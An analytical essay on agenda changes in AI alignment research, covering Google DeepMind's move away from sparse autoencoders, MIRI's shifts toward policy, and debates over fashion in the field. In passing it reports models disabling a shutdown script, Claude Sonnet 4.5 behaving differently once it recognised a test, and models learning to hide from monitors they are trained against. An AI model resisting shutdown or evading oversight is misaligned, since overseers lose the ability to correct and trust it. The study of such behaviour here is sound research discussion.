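| Kind of reason | What the team claimed | What an outsider could check at the time |
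|---|---|---|
| **Disconfirming evidence** | SAEs lost to simple methods on several tasks, and complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach | The SAE results, but not how much longer reverse-engineering needed |
| **Changed systems** | Models now showed behaviour worth studying directly, and worked in ways that defeated many older techniques | That models had changed, and that some techniques no longer applied |
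| **A better route** | Partial understanding and simple tools could already help with safety problems | A handful of examples, with no systematic comparison |

The disconfirming evidence included obstacles that had persisted through years of work. When researchers disable part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate and hide the effect. Larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in their errors, so the errors aren't merely noise, and Google DeepMind saw no sign of the errors going away. These obstacles are evidence against near-complete understanding arriving soon, but weaker evidence against it arriving eventually, which the team didn't rule out.

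As models changed, the team could study behaviours that researchers had previously only speculated about, such as models recognising when people were testing them. But the newer models also reason in long chains of text and use software tools. Many older techniques explain how a network produces a single output, and they fail when a model reaches its answer through thousands of partly random steps. Outsiders could check this reason for changing agendas because it concerns a specific assumption behind the older techniques.

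The main example of a better route came from Anthropic. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, but the model had also become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts, and subtracted the difference to make it less aware of being tested. The rate of misbehaviour then rose to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the subtraction might have pushed the model towards misbehaving, but doesn't think that happened.

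This is good evidence that simple tools and partial understanding can be useful. It is weaker evidence for choosing a proxy task first, because the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking an idea at the end, but not particularly helpful along the way. Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the DeepMind team had deprioritized SAEs, so the example can't explain that decision.

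A second example comes from the team's own work. Some models disabled a shutdown script when told that they would be shut down before finishing a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's researchers read the written reasoning of one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to look inside the network. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

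### What the critics said

Richard Ngo doubted that anyone can name a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs in advance. He also objected to wanting results within about ten years, because he thought this creates a sense of scarcity that steers people away from fundamental science. He feared that pragmatic interpretability would at best become engineering, and at worst a way of producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Rohin Shah, one of the Google DeepMind researchers behind the SAE test, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. Ngo later clarified that he considered the new agenda more principled than much of the field.

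Their disagreement is partly about how AI safety will be achieved, which no SAE experiment could settle. Many partial safeguards might reduce the risk substantially, in which case waiting for a deep theory of intelligence would leave avoidable risk in place. But if preventing disaster requires such a theory, even a hundred useful monitoring tools may not provide it. Members of the Google DeepMind team disagree about how much of the field should do curiosity-driven science. The team argues only that the next researcher should probably lean towards practical work because curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value warrants, a claim for which it gives no figures.

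Bau defends curiosity for a different reason. He thinks interpretability's most important job is to improve human understanding in a world full of capable AI, ahead of catching models that deceive people. Someone with that goal could accept every negative result about SAEs and still have little reason to follow the team. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, offers some support for the view that understanding has practical benefits. In 2013, for instance, researchers used a new way of explaining an image classifier to build a better one, and later discoveries about language models led to improved designs. But these examples mostly concern performance and don't show that understanding makes AI safer.

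A different worry is that scores on practical tasks will crowd out understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* distinguishes between judging a method by what it teaches researchers about how a model works and judging it by how much it improves a chosen measure. A method can do well by either standard and badly by the other. The paper predicts that the second standard will take over because its results are much easier to read, until researchers say "we learned something" when they mean only that a number went up.

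Google DeepMind answers that researchers can test their understanding of a model with a proxy task. In one such task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked others, who didn't know the goal, to discover it. Researchers can also make a prediction that anyone can check. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should stop it from refusing.

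That is a good answer to the claim that such tasks can't measure understanding, but it doesn't remove the pressure the critic describes. The team itself thinks interpretability contributes to safety today mostly by improving methods, because insights about present models may not carry over to later ones. It discovered that models have an internal signal for whether they recognise a person or thing, but it values this more as evidence that SAEs can uncover surprises than for what it reveals about models. The team also warns that people can optimise a proxy too hard. For example, a lie detector that recognised only a model's explicit decision to lie could get a perfect score and still miss real deception.

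Four days after the team's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the fullest case for the old goal of fully understanding models. He compares such understanding to finding a bug with a debugger, which shows what a program is doing at each step, rather than guessing from its printed output. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working, which matters if future systems are very different from today's.

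Gao disputes the claim that progress has been disappointing. He points out that in 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour, and they left out other parts of the network. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But his team trains its models from scratch to be easy to interpret, whereas the 2022 work explained an existing model. He expects the technique could be extended to existing models, which would make the comparison much stronger.

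One commenter replied that no person could keep all the detail of a modern AI system in mind, and that even a complete answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter asked how ambitious researchers' work would differ from pragmatic work if they settled for good but incomplete arguments. Another commenter defended Gao, pointing out that developers who train a model against a practical monitoring tool may teach it to hide what the tool detects. Google DeepMind thinks reverse-engineering should continue as one of several bets. It expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models, so it worries less than Gao that methods won't carry over. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a third position, that both camps are right about something important but also miss something.

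### Applying the questions

Interpretability results from 2026 may show which side was right about the methods, but nobody had them when the team decided. Judged by what people knew in 2025, the team answers some of the nine questions from the previous section well and others badly. Its answers are usually better for SAEs than for the wider pivot.

The team's case is weakest on whether it set a standard of failure beforehand. The team says it made a prediction, and the design of the test fits that account. But it defined success loosely, as ideally beating the baseline, or else coming close to it in an interestingly different way. Someone could argue that the best SAE probes came close enough to meet the second criterion. Smith and colleagues give no numerical threshold and mention no dated record that an outsider could check. The team also names no point at which it had agreed to stop pursuing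 reverse-engineering as a whole.

The timing suggests that evidence, rather than fashion, led the team to move away from SAEs. The team moved after several studies produced negative results, which it reported in detail. SAEs were still popular at the time, and there was no obvious trend away from them to follow. The reason for the team's wider pivot is less clear, since other researchers had already argued for similar ideas and the team says that they influenced it.

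Linear probes and steering, which the team now tries early, had already beaten SAEs in tests of detecting and changing known concepts. Nobody had tested the pragmatic agenda as a whole in a comparable way. Such a test could give two similar teams the same safety problem and have one begin with a proxy task and the other with open-ended exploration. The team could point to successes, but it chose them itself, and the most prominent came from a group that works differently.

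The team is unusually clear about its goal and how it plans to reach it. It still wants artificial general intelligence to go well, and admits that its earlier work had in practice aimed at general understanding. It had no firm estimate of crowding, but named work for newcomers, such as finding out what a model learns during reasoning training.

The team can point to a result that changed its mind about SAEs. It said that success would have been a sign that the technique deserved more work, so failure should have changed its view. But it also admitted that both successes and failures were unexpectedly hard to interpret, so it is unclear by how much. No single result stands out for the wider pivot. The team says that its belief in the new approach comes from many projects, and that the Sonnet 4.5 example isn't crucial to it. That may be an honest description of how experienced researchers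 change their minds, but it gives critics no particular result to refute.

The team said it would consider returning to SAEs if it found an especially important and manageable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the main flaws of SAEs. It would also welcome any complex method that verifiably worked on an important proxy task, including one from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team didn't specify how much progress would be enough, but these conditions could realistically be met, and other researchers could tell if the team ignored them.

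Fashion is a poor explanation for the team's decision to step back from SAEs, because much of the field was still pursuing them, including many people who had built on the team's work. The move to pragmatic interpretability is harder to judge, because that agenda had respected supporters and an obvious appeal to an employer that builds AI models, and the evidence that it was the better route was still thin. An outsider in December 2025 could reasonably have trusted the team's reasons for doing less SAE research while waiting for better evidence before following the team into the new agenda.

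## MIRI's changes of direction in 2020 and 2024

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published very little about the main research project it gave up in 2020, whereas Google DeepMind published its results on sparse autoencoders in enough detail for critics to argue about them. MIRI later made policy and public communication its priorities, a strategy it set out in full in January 2024. It had no particular new direction to take when it gave up the project, but its later move took it into a subject that had just become popular. Fashion is therefore a more plausible explanation for the later move, though public attention can also be a good reason to start a public campaign.

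### From steady progress to failure

In December 2017, MIRI (2017) told donors that its view of the strategic landscape had changed and that it was starting new research directions alongside agent foundations. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, explained in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that he wanted an alternative to gradient descent that would be easier to understand and to align from the start. Gradient descent trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their numbers to reduce errors. MIRI's researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language that suits mathematical work.

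Soares called the aim deconfusion, which roughly means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He acknowledged that outsiders would see few practical demonstrations and that, for now, people would have to judge the results mostly through abstract arguments. That also makes it hard to notice when such a project is failing. Soares was optimistic, though, and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

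A year later, MIRI (2019) asked donors for $1 million and planned to add about ten people to its research team of 20. Soares reported "steady progress", by which he meant that he felt less confused each week. For example, researchers would realise that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. But the work was slower than he had expected, and he was disappointed by how much time had gone into clearing up confusion. He still expected exciting results "reasonably soon".

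In December 2020, MIRI (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed". Soares explained that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was flawed. He stopped partly because the work was too slow given how soon he thought very powerful AI might arrive. As explained earlier, a deadline can justify stopping a project without knowing why it failed.

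One more year without exciting results wouldn't normally justify such a large change of mind. Suppose Soares had been 70% confident in 2019 that the project was on a productive track. Suppose also that a productive project had a 50% chance of an exciting result within a year and an unproductive one had a 5% chance. After a year without one, his confidence should have fallen to:

0.70 × 0.50 ÷ (0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.95) ≈ 0.55

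Something else must have mattered too, perhaps the deadline or experiments that went worse than the public knew. MIRI did say that its researchers ran more decisive experiments in 2020, after many of them moved into shared houses in the countryside during the pandemic. The 2019 statement may also have been more optimistic than MIRI's private view, since it appeared in a fundraising appeal.

### Leaving without a destination

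MIRI had left one agenda without choosing another. It was considering whether to host several different approaches, commit to an entirely new one or carry some of its old ideas forward. It remained pessimistic about most proposals from other groups, and said its next directions were "not likely to resemble" those popular elsewhere.

MIRI gave up its main project while rejecting the popular alternatives, which is strong evidence that it wasn't following fashion. A researcher who changes agendas for status would move to a more prestigious one. MIRI also had to admit to its donors that the work they had paid to expand hadn't succeeded. A desire to protect its reputation for independence could explain why MIRI avoided other people's agendas, but not why it left its own. However, an outsider can't rule out that the researchers who were living together swayed one another.

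It is harder to say whether leaving was justified. Suppose MIRI had a 4% chance of success with the old agenda. If it searched and found a better one, its chance would rise to 20%. If it found nothing, it could return to the old agenda, but the lost time would reduce its chance to 2%. Leaving would then be worthwhile only if the search had more than a one in nine chance of finding a better agenda.

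MIRI thought poorly of most existing proposals, which gave it more reason to search but also reason to think the search might well fail. It had less to lose from failure because it let some staff try to rescue the old work. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory behind that work.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

MIRI had decided in 2018 to keep most results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares argued that some insights might help people build dangerous AI sooner, that researchers thought more freely in private, and that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took too much time. He admitted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit, collaborate, get feedback and raise money. He didn't mention that outsiders also learn very little from a secret project that fails. Someone who now wants to replace gradient descent can't find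 out what MIRI tried or where it got stuck.

MIRI staff were careful about how they discussed the undisclosed research in public. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris said that he mostly worked on it and that it involved various kinds of mathematics. MIRI did publish other work in 2020, including new mathematical frameworks for thinking about agents, but warned that it was unrepresentative. By contrast, when Abram Demski moved from decision theory towards learning theory at MIRI, he wrote up his reasons, so other researchers could read them and disagree.

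Soares and Yudkowsky had helped devise the project and had good reason to want it to succeed, so their loss of hope is easy to believe. But both based their opinions on the same unpublished work, and Soares couldn't say what had gone wrong. Their verdict is good evidence that MIRI's attempt failed, but much weaker evidence that nobody should try the idea again.

When MIRI (2025) sought donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked what its recent projects had cost and produced, and roughly how many hours had gone into secret ones. An employee replied that the big research push had been "absolutely the right bet" but had yielded essentially nothing. The employee also said that MIRI seemed good at estimating its chances in advance. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check estimates that MIRI never published.

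The employee also said that MIRI preferred donors who would fund a range of unusual experiments without a full justification for each. That may suit a donor who already trusts MIRI, but it doesn't help a researcher decide whether to work on something similar.

### Putting policy above research

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting some research on a smaller scale and explaining its views. MIRI (2023) announced in October that technical research was no longer its top priority. MIRI (2024) then described a new strategy, whose main objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Public communication would support that objective, and research would probably be the third priority.

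Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, said that a combination of two developments had changed its view:

- **Less hope in research.** MIRI had become more doubtful that anyone would solve alignment in time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected.
- **More hope in persuasion.** The public and policymakers had responded better than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that treated extinction as a serious risk.

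Bourgon thought the policy efforts in MIRI's new strategy were "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to do so.

In 2018, Soares had argued for nearly the opposite. He wrote that outreach already accounted for most of the safety-motivated research activity in the world, and that MIRI was better suited to research. His argument was mainly about influencing other researchers, so it didn't rule out a campaign aimed at the public. In 2023, MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, explained that MIRI had wrongly expected everyone else to dismiss the arguments because people in technology so often had. Media appearances and polling had shown otherwise. This is a good reason to change course, because Duleba identified both an assumption and the evidence against it.

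### A response to evidence or to attention?

MIRI explains its change of direction by citing both changed circumstances and a better route to the same goal. It also says openly that it was responding to public attention. Attention is usually a poor guide to the merit of a research agenda, because press coverage doesn't make a theorem more useful. But a campaign for a treaty needs people to listen, so public interest is direct evidence that the campaign might work.

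Suppose MIRI had once given research a 3% chance of preventing disaster and policy a 0.5% chance. Its growing pessimism then lowered its estimate for research to 1%, while the public's response raised its estimate for policy to 2.5%. Policy would now be the better choice, although neither change alone would have put it ahead. MIRI gave no such figures, but it could have had a good reason to move to policy even if it would not have moved without the public attention.

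However, the evidence covered only the first step of the plan. A popular article shows that people will read about extinction, but not that rival governments will agree to stop building AI or could enforce such an agreement.

MIRI began cutting back its research in late 2020, and in late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". Its pessimism therefore came well before the surge of public interest in 2023, though it chose policy during that surge. Soares said that morale had been low in recent years and that he hadn't seen many hopeful paths until wider awareness of AI opened up new political possibilities. He may have been describing a real opportunity, but discouraged people can also overrate the first hopeful plan they find.

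Money doesn't explain the move well. In December 2024, MIRI still didn't know whether the funders of its alignment research would pay for the new work, though it thought the simpler message might be easier to fund. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its next fundraiser raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. Gifts of $10 million and $2.9 million followed in early 2026, about two years after MIRI had published its strategy.

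MIRI has kept to that strategy. MIRI (2025) described separate teams for communications and governance, and only a small amount of in-house alignment research. Its projected 2026 budget included $2.3 million for "research", but that figure covered most of its governance work. In *Announcing* (2026), MIRI again described its work as informing policymakers and the public about the need for a global halt. Soares took a similar position in an interview for Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), proposing that the United States and China monitor advanced AI chips as they would the material for nuclear weapons.

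### Objections and replies

One objection came from Lisa Thiergart, then MIRI's research manager. She agreed that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength over a longer period. She didn't expect much success with regulation within one to three years, so she wanted more technical work aimed at government advisers and the people who run AI laboratories. MIRI included her dissent in a footnote to the strategy.

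A reader of the same post thought that researchers might still solve alignment within ten years. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. Physicists once spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, because they shared a mistaken idea of space and time. If alignment researchers share a similar mistake, their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20. This is a serious objection to the claim that research is hopeless, but a weaker one to the claim that it will be too slow, because MIRI could accept that a breakthrough was possible and still not want to depend on one.

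Another reader worried that MIRI would lose its credibility if alignment soon appeared to make progress. Someone replying from MIRI's side accepted that people should trust MIRI's other views less if it turned out to be wrong about this. They also said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they thought alignment could be solved in time.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of MIRI called the change probably a net negative, because MIRI would fail to influence politics but would discourage people from doing technical research. Nobody could test the prediction about politics at the time. MIRI should have counted the discouragement as a possible harm in its own comparison, since an influential group that gives up on research may lead others to give up too.

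Other critics doubt that evidence changes MIRI's views at all. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one of them quoted a review in which Clara Collier argued that Yudkowsky and Soares had reached the same conclusions about neural networks as about the hand-written AI programs they once expected. A MIRI employee replied that the type of system had never been central to the argument, and that neural networks made the danger worse because nobody designs their inner workings. Both may be right about different things. MIRI has changed its plans several times, but it has believed since about 2003 that powerful AI is very dangerous by default.

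### Applying the questions

| Question | Leaving the 2017 project | Putting policy first |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set beforehand? | None in public, beyond expecting results "reasonably soon" | None in public |
| Evidence or attention? | It followed three years of work, with no popular alternative in view | The pessimism came before the attention, and the choice of policy came during it |
| Does the new agenda pass the old test? | There was no new agenda | Unknown. A treaty could also come too late |
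| Same goal and a stated route? | Same goal, no route | Same broad goal, with a route through public opinion and an international agreement |
| Independent judgements? | Mainly two leaders who had worked on the same project | MIRI's leaders, plus the reactions of people outside the field |
| Crowding? | It planned to avoid popular directions | It argued that few scientists were explaining the danger candidly |
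| Which result, and its opposite? | Slow progress, with no single public result | The public's response. Indifference would probably have kept MIRI out of policy |
| What would bring it back? | A way to fix the project, which some staff were looking for | Perhaps good reason to think that researchers could solve alignment in time |
| Popularity reversed? | It would very probably still have left | Nobody can fully separate popularity from the evidence |

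The answers about 2020 suggest that MIRI was unlikely to be following fashion, but they don't let an outsider judge whether it was right to end the research. The reasons for the 2024 change are much easier to examine because MIRI published them along with a colleague's dissent. An outsider who accepts those reasons still has to decide how much of MIRI's new hope came from better prospects for a treaty and how much came from finally having an audience.

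## Disputed cases of fashion in alignment research

Critics within the field have described three group changes as fashion, or something close to it: the rush into sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after late 2023, the adoption of pragmatic interpretability after December 2025, and the much slower shift from theory to experiments on current models. The nine questions deal with one person's decision, but people like Nadia, Felix and Grace can all move in the same month, and calling the whole group fashionable would be unfair to those like Nadia and Grace.

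An observer therefore has to estimate how many people would have changed agendas without the social signals. Published explanations are a poor sample for this estimate. When Google DeepMind's team explained its change of direction, a longtime sceptic of mechanistic interpretability thanked Nanda for the explanation and said that most people pivot quietly.

### The rush into sparse autoencoders

The main sign of fashion here is that much of the work on SAEs came well before the testing. The two probing studies that compared SAEs with simple methods came out only in 2025. By then, according to Smith and colleagues, much of the interpretability community had put a lot of energy into SAEs. They speculated that the field had over-invested, because they thought the best justification for so much work was the hope that SAEs would transform everything else people wanted to do with interpretability.

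Their opinion deserves attention because they had contributed to the work on SAEs. But it concerns how much effort went into SAEs, and researchers can put too much effort into a tool because they honestly misjudge its promise.

Smith and colleagues also found a way such a mistake could arise. Researchers often judged an SAE by sampling its components at random and checking how well people could interpret each one. This gives a component that is active on one text in a hundred the same weight as one that is always active. Suppose an SAE has 990 understandable components, each active on 1% of texts, and ten incomprehensible ones that are active on every text. The SAE looks excellent on average because 99% of its components make sense. But a typical text activates about ten of each kind, so about half of the active components a researcher sees are incomprehensible. Researchers who trusted the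 average had misleading evidence in favour of SAEs.

Anyone with a web browser could run a cruder check on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs that shows which components respond to whatever sentence a visitor types. According to Smith and colleagues, these components don't seem to match a clear explanation perfectly, but SAEs still find far more structure than chance would produce. Both enthusiasts and sceptics could have found support for their views on the site.

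Another alleged sign of fashion is a shortage of published negative results. Smith and colleagues named three parallel projects with negative findings, which is a small number only if many more groups made such comparisons. Newcomers got a fair picture if there were four groups and three reported failures. If there were thirty and most didn't report their results, the picture was badly skewed, but newcomers would still have been responding to the evidence they had.

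The innocent explanation is that researchers were quickly exploring sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a promising new tool. The possible benefits were large enough to justify a lot of work, even if success was unlikely. SAEs also improved. Matryoshka SAEs, a fairly small change to the training, substantially reduced feature absorption, a flaw in which a specific component takes over cases that a more general one should cover. By Lakatos's standard, the improved SAEs should also have predicted or achieved something new, and they still had few successes on practical tasks.

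The sceptic who thanked Nanda gave a harsher explanation, urging the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture" because the approach had dominated for years and its failure was, in their view, entirely foreseeable. So many readers disagreed that the sceptic added a note saying they were surprised and asking readers to mark the parts they rejected. One reader replied that all of society has this problem and that admiring people can be good motivation. Another argued that in many areas a few people have far more impact than everyone else, but accepted that people can overrate rare geniuses.

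Following a few researchers can be sensible if they are much better than others at choosing agendas, not only at carrying them out. Sceptics of interpretability can point to an earlier list of unsolved safety problems that deliberately left it out, so their doubts predate the finding that sparse autoencoders performed worse than linear probes. But doubting interpretability in general is much easier than predicting that specific result.

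Answering the nine questions reveals little about this group because the field had no agreed standard of failure. The most useful evidence would be when people started and what they had seen by then. For example, if a training programme kept its old application forms, an observer could count how many applicants for SAE projects mentioned a result and how many mentioned only a person or a laboratory.

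Knowing how researchers responded to the negative results would also help show why they had joined. Those who joined because of the evidence should have left, fixed a specific flaw or explained why the tests were unfair. The 44 outputs that Arb Research listed under sparse coding in 2025 could include all of these responses, as well as papers from people who carried on because everyone around them did. Honest over-optimism and fashion explain what outsiders know of the rush about equally well.

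### Following the pragmatic pivot

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change of direction in December 2025, after years of its own disappointing work. Someone who read the announcement and changed agenda the next month had only the announcement as evidence. That may have been a good enough reason to move, but if twenty researchers moved for that reason, their decisions would still reflect only one team's judgement.

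*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attracted supporters, but it is hard to say how many changed their work because of it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, which criticises the agenda, describes it as a worldview that the writer has been "seeing more of lately". That is one person's impression, and people may express a view without changing their work.

Arb Research's survey could be a rough baseline, because the year it covers ended on 30 November 2025, just before the announcement. A later count using the same categories would show whether the group had grown. The count would have to exclude people who had only relabelled their work, since researchers were using probes and steering long before anyone called that work pragmatic.

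Even a perfect count wouldn't show why people moved, because the announcement came with both arguments and a famous name. The order of events in 2025 helps a little. The negative SAE results were public months before the December announcement, so researchers who changed course in between weren't responding to it. Those who moved only after the announcement, but gave the same SAE results as their main reason, have to explain why they didn't move sooner. Some will have a good reason, such as not having read the results until the announcement drew attention to them.

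A commenter on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) thinks that Redwood Research, a non-profit that did much of the early work on AI control, chose the subject for reasons that depended on its own position and the state of the field. In the commenter's opinion, many junior people took up the work without understanding those reasons and "kinda wasted their time".

The commenter mostly blames how the field trains people. Small grants and training programmes expected newcomers to start building things on about the third day. Newcomers might have done better to spend six weeks reading Redwood's arguments and two more weeks writing proposals for experiments that AI companies could run. Junior researchers may also have wrongly feared that a mentor would disapprove of so much reading. On this account, newcomers copied the most respected people because nobody wanted the job of directing the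 field. The commenter gives no figures, but an observer could test the idea by asking people new to AI control research why Redwood chose it.

Pragmatic interpretability is an even better test case because its followers are supposed to choose a proxy task and try the simplest methods first. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* discusses a recent method that uses one language model to describe another model's activations in words. Its developers admit that they can't tell which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the describing model could invent structure. Such a tool is attractive because anyone can read its output. A researcher who adopts it without checking whether it beats a simpler method is skipping the step that made the agenda pragmatic.

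Of the nine questions, the one about going back is especially useful for judging followers. A follower who says she would return to reverse-engineering if it solved an important proxy task is watching the evidence. If she would return only when Google DeepMind did, she is leaving the decision to that team, and her move should count as part of the team's. The questions could sort individual followers reasonably well, but they can't show what share of the group followed fashion unless somebody asks a representative sample, including people who considered the move and stayed.

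### Why easy problems attract people

The shift towards experiments on current models has lasted about a decade and involved far more people, so the accusations are broader and harder to test. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth compares most of the field to a drunk who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He explains how this happens mainly through the example of Alice, who left a hard problem, and Bob, who stayed with an easier one.

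A field can shift toward easier problems without anyone following fashion. Suppose 100 newcomers start on hard problems and 100 on easier ones, and that people stay only if they get results within a year. If ten people in the first group get results and sixty in the second, the field goes from an even split to six to one in favor of the easier problems. Everyone who left did so for lack of progress, so they acted on evidence, even if the field has ended up on the wrong problems.

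Wentworth's second explanation comes closer to fashion. He imagines Carol, who is working on how to get a model to reveal what it knows. She realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and briefly wonders how anyone could manage without reliable sensors. She sees nowhere to start, flinches and returns to an easier problem. She may later say that work on the easier problem is useful progress, or that future AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that people like Carol most often don't consider the question at all, because their friends and colleagues treat the easier work as useful. If Carol would have gone back to the hard problem had they been less encouraging, her choice depended on a social signal.

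He also describes how a company might select ideas. The head of a hypothetical AI company wants to build powerful AI first and needs a safety strategy. One expert's view rules out racing and another's barely allows it, so the company adopts a version of the second. Both experts may be sincere, and so may everyone the company then hires. But the second view is now popular partly because it is convenient, so newcomers who judge it by its number of supporters will overestimate the evidence for it.

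Wentworth apologises to researchers for speculating about their thinking. He expects that someone who is argued out of one rationalisation will promptly find another. This makes his theory hard to refute, because he could read even a good reply to his criticism as a cleverer rationalisation.

One commenter doubted that people would flinch from valid arguments against every kind of useless work, and was fairly sure that Wentworth couldn't convince the commenter's friends that their agendas were doomed. Another replied that one mistaken belief can keep someone from seeing many flaws. For example, a researcher who is attached to confining an AI may refuse to believe that it could become vastly more capable, and will then also miss the danger in releasing AI systems gradually and recalling any that misbehave. This is plausible, but a critic's favourite belief could also keep the critic from noticing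 things.

People who know the field disagree about whether its researchers are trying to solve the main problem. One commenter said that nearly all the alignment researchers they knew claimed to be working on it, and that about 90% were doing work that looked good by that standard. Someone else, who had met 100 to 200 AI safety people in about two years, thought the vast majority were doing comfortable work with visible results. Neither had a random sample. The first commenter was talking mainly about friends at a few organisations and acknowledged that academics and trainees might be very different.

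Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and let them form a mostly separate community. One reviewer objected that he got some checkable facts wrong, including the technical backgrounds of participants in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The reviewer thought most of his essay was a complaint about other people's taste from someone who likes physics-style research. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference Wentworth had praised, was flattered but didn't want the event drawn into a culture war. The organiser also called SAEs exciting and research on debate vitally important. A separate community would have its own admired people and favourite problems, so it could develop new fashions in place of the old ones.

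### Whether arguments about impact became rationalisations

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers came to justify their work by its expected effect on how AI turns out. The future could go in so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find one in which the work they already want to do is helpful. Money, prestige or a strong wish to have an impact can then influence which future they think about. Ngo believes that this reasoning helped alignment researchers speed up AI in the name of safety, and that colleagues didn't challenge them because they were too afraid of powerful people or too ready to assume good faith.

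The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied in detail. The table sets out three of the arguments they discussed, including one about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.

| Argument for the work | Ngo's objection | The Anthropic researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback is a first step towards supervising more capable AI | The next step mostly never came | Researchers need to understand the simple method before they can tell whether a complex one adds anything |
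| Faster progress now leaves fewer easy gains for a sudden jump later | People used this to defend speeding up almost anything | The argument looks bad or half-baked in retrospect |
| Language models are a safer route than systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning | The same companies then added reinforcement learning to their language models | Language models are safer, partly because people can read much of their reasoning |

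Ngo considers the sequence in the last row significant evidence that the argument was insincere. The evidence seems weaker than that, because a sincere person might have done the same things as an insincere one. Someone could sincerely fear an agent that learns everything by trial and error in a simulated world and still think that a little reinforcement learning would make a language model safer.

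His testimony about himself is more persuasive. He says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. The admission is embarrassing, which makes it easier to believe, though it covers only one person and he made it years later. His claims about others are less reliable. He retracted his claim that the head of a company had been unwilling to hold back an important paper after he saw further evidence.

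A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague explained how rewards could have this effect without anybody lying. In early 2023 the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them room to write out their thoughts, but decided not to publish or pursue them. Groups get little credit for holding back such work, and this one had trouble keeping people and raising money, although its funding has grown in 2026. The researcher thinks rewards rarely make people act against their beliefs, and more often shift those beliefs until the rewarded action seems harmless or even helpful. If so, asking researchers whether they believe in their work won't detect fashion, because those following a fashion will sincerely say yes.

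The Anthropic researcher countered that Ngo was himself open to intellectual fads, because he trusted too much in his own ability to recognise progress by argument. In the researcher's view, practical applications help people tell real insights from imaginary ones. Ngo replied that asking only whether a method works reveals very little, and that he had started far from agent foundations and kept moving towards it as he learned more. Both men say they are responding to evidence, and each has a stake in his own answer.

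### The bet on deep learning and the alternatives

Defenders of the empirical turn can point out that its central prediction has held up. Paul Christiano, whose writings shaped prosaic alignment, argued that powerful AI might come from existing methods without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. Ngo agrees that this prediction has held up, but objects that it didn't settle which research to do. People could use a deeper theory of intelligence to align ordinary neural networks, an option he thinks Christiano's classification left out. The success of deep learning is therefore a strong reason to prepare for neural networks, but a weaker reason to prefer experiments on today's models over theory.

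Another defence is that the field had no better option. In the discussion of Ngo's first essay in the series, one reader suggested that alignment work sped up AI simply because making AI more capable was much easier than aligning it. If so, a disappointing outcome doesn't show that anyone chose badly.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) finds few alternatives. It says machine-learning researchers were hard to convince because theorists warned of dangerous AI before experiments could support them. By its count, safety-minded people won only two of six political battles connected with OpenAI. A pact between the leading companies might also have failed, because rivals were close behind. By July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had matched OpenAI's o3 on one index of capabilities. The essay is still somewhat sympathetic to Ngo's complaint that certain alignment research closely resembles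 work to make AI more capable.

Even if the lack of a better route justified the shift, some researchers could still have joined it for the prestige.

Ngo recalls that when a colleague at DeepMind argued in 2019 that powerful AI would arrive within about six years, almost nobody there was sympathetic except one of the company's founders. Fashion is therefore a poor explanation for holding that view in 2019. It becomes much more plausible once the view leads to well-paid jobs, although by then the evidence for the view is also stronger.

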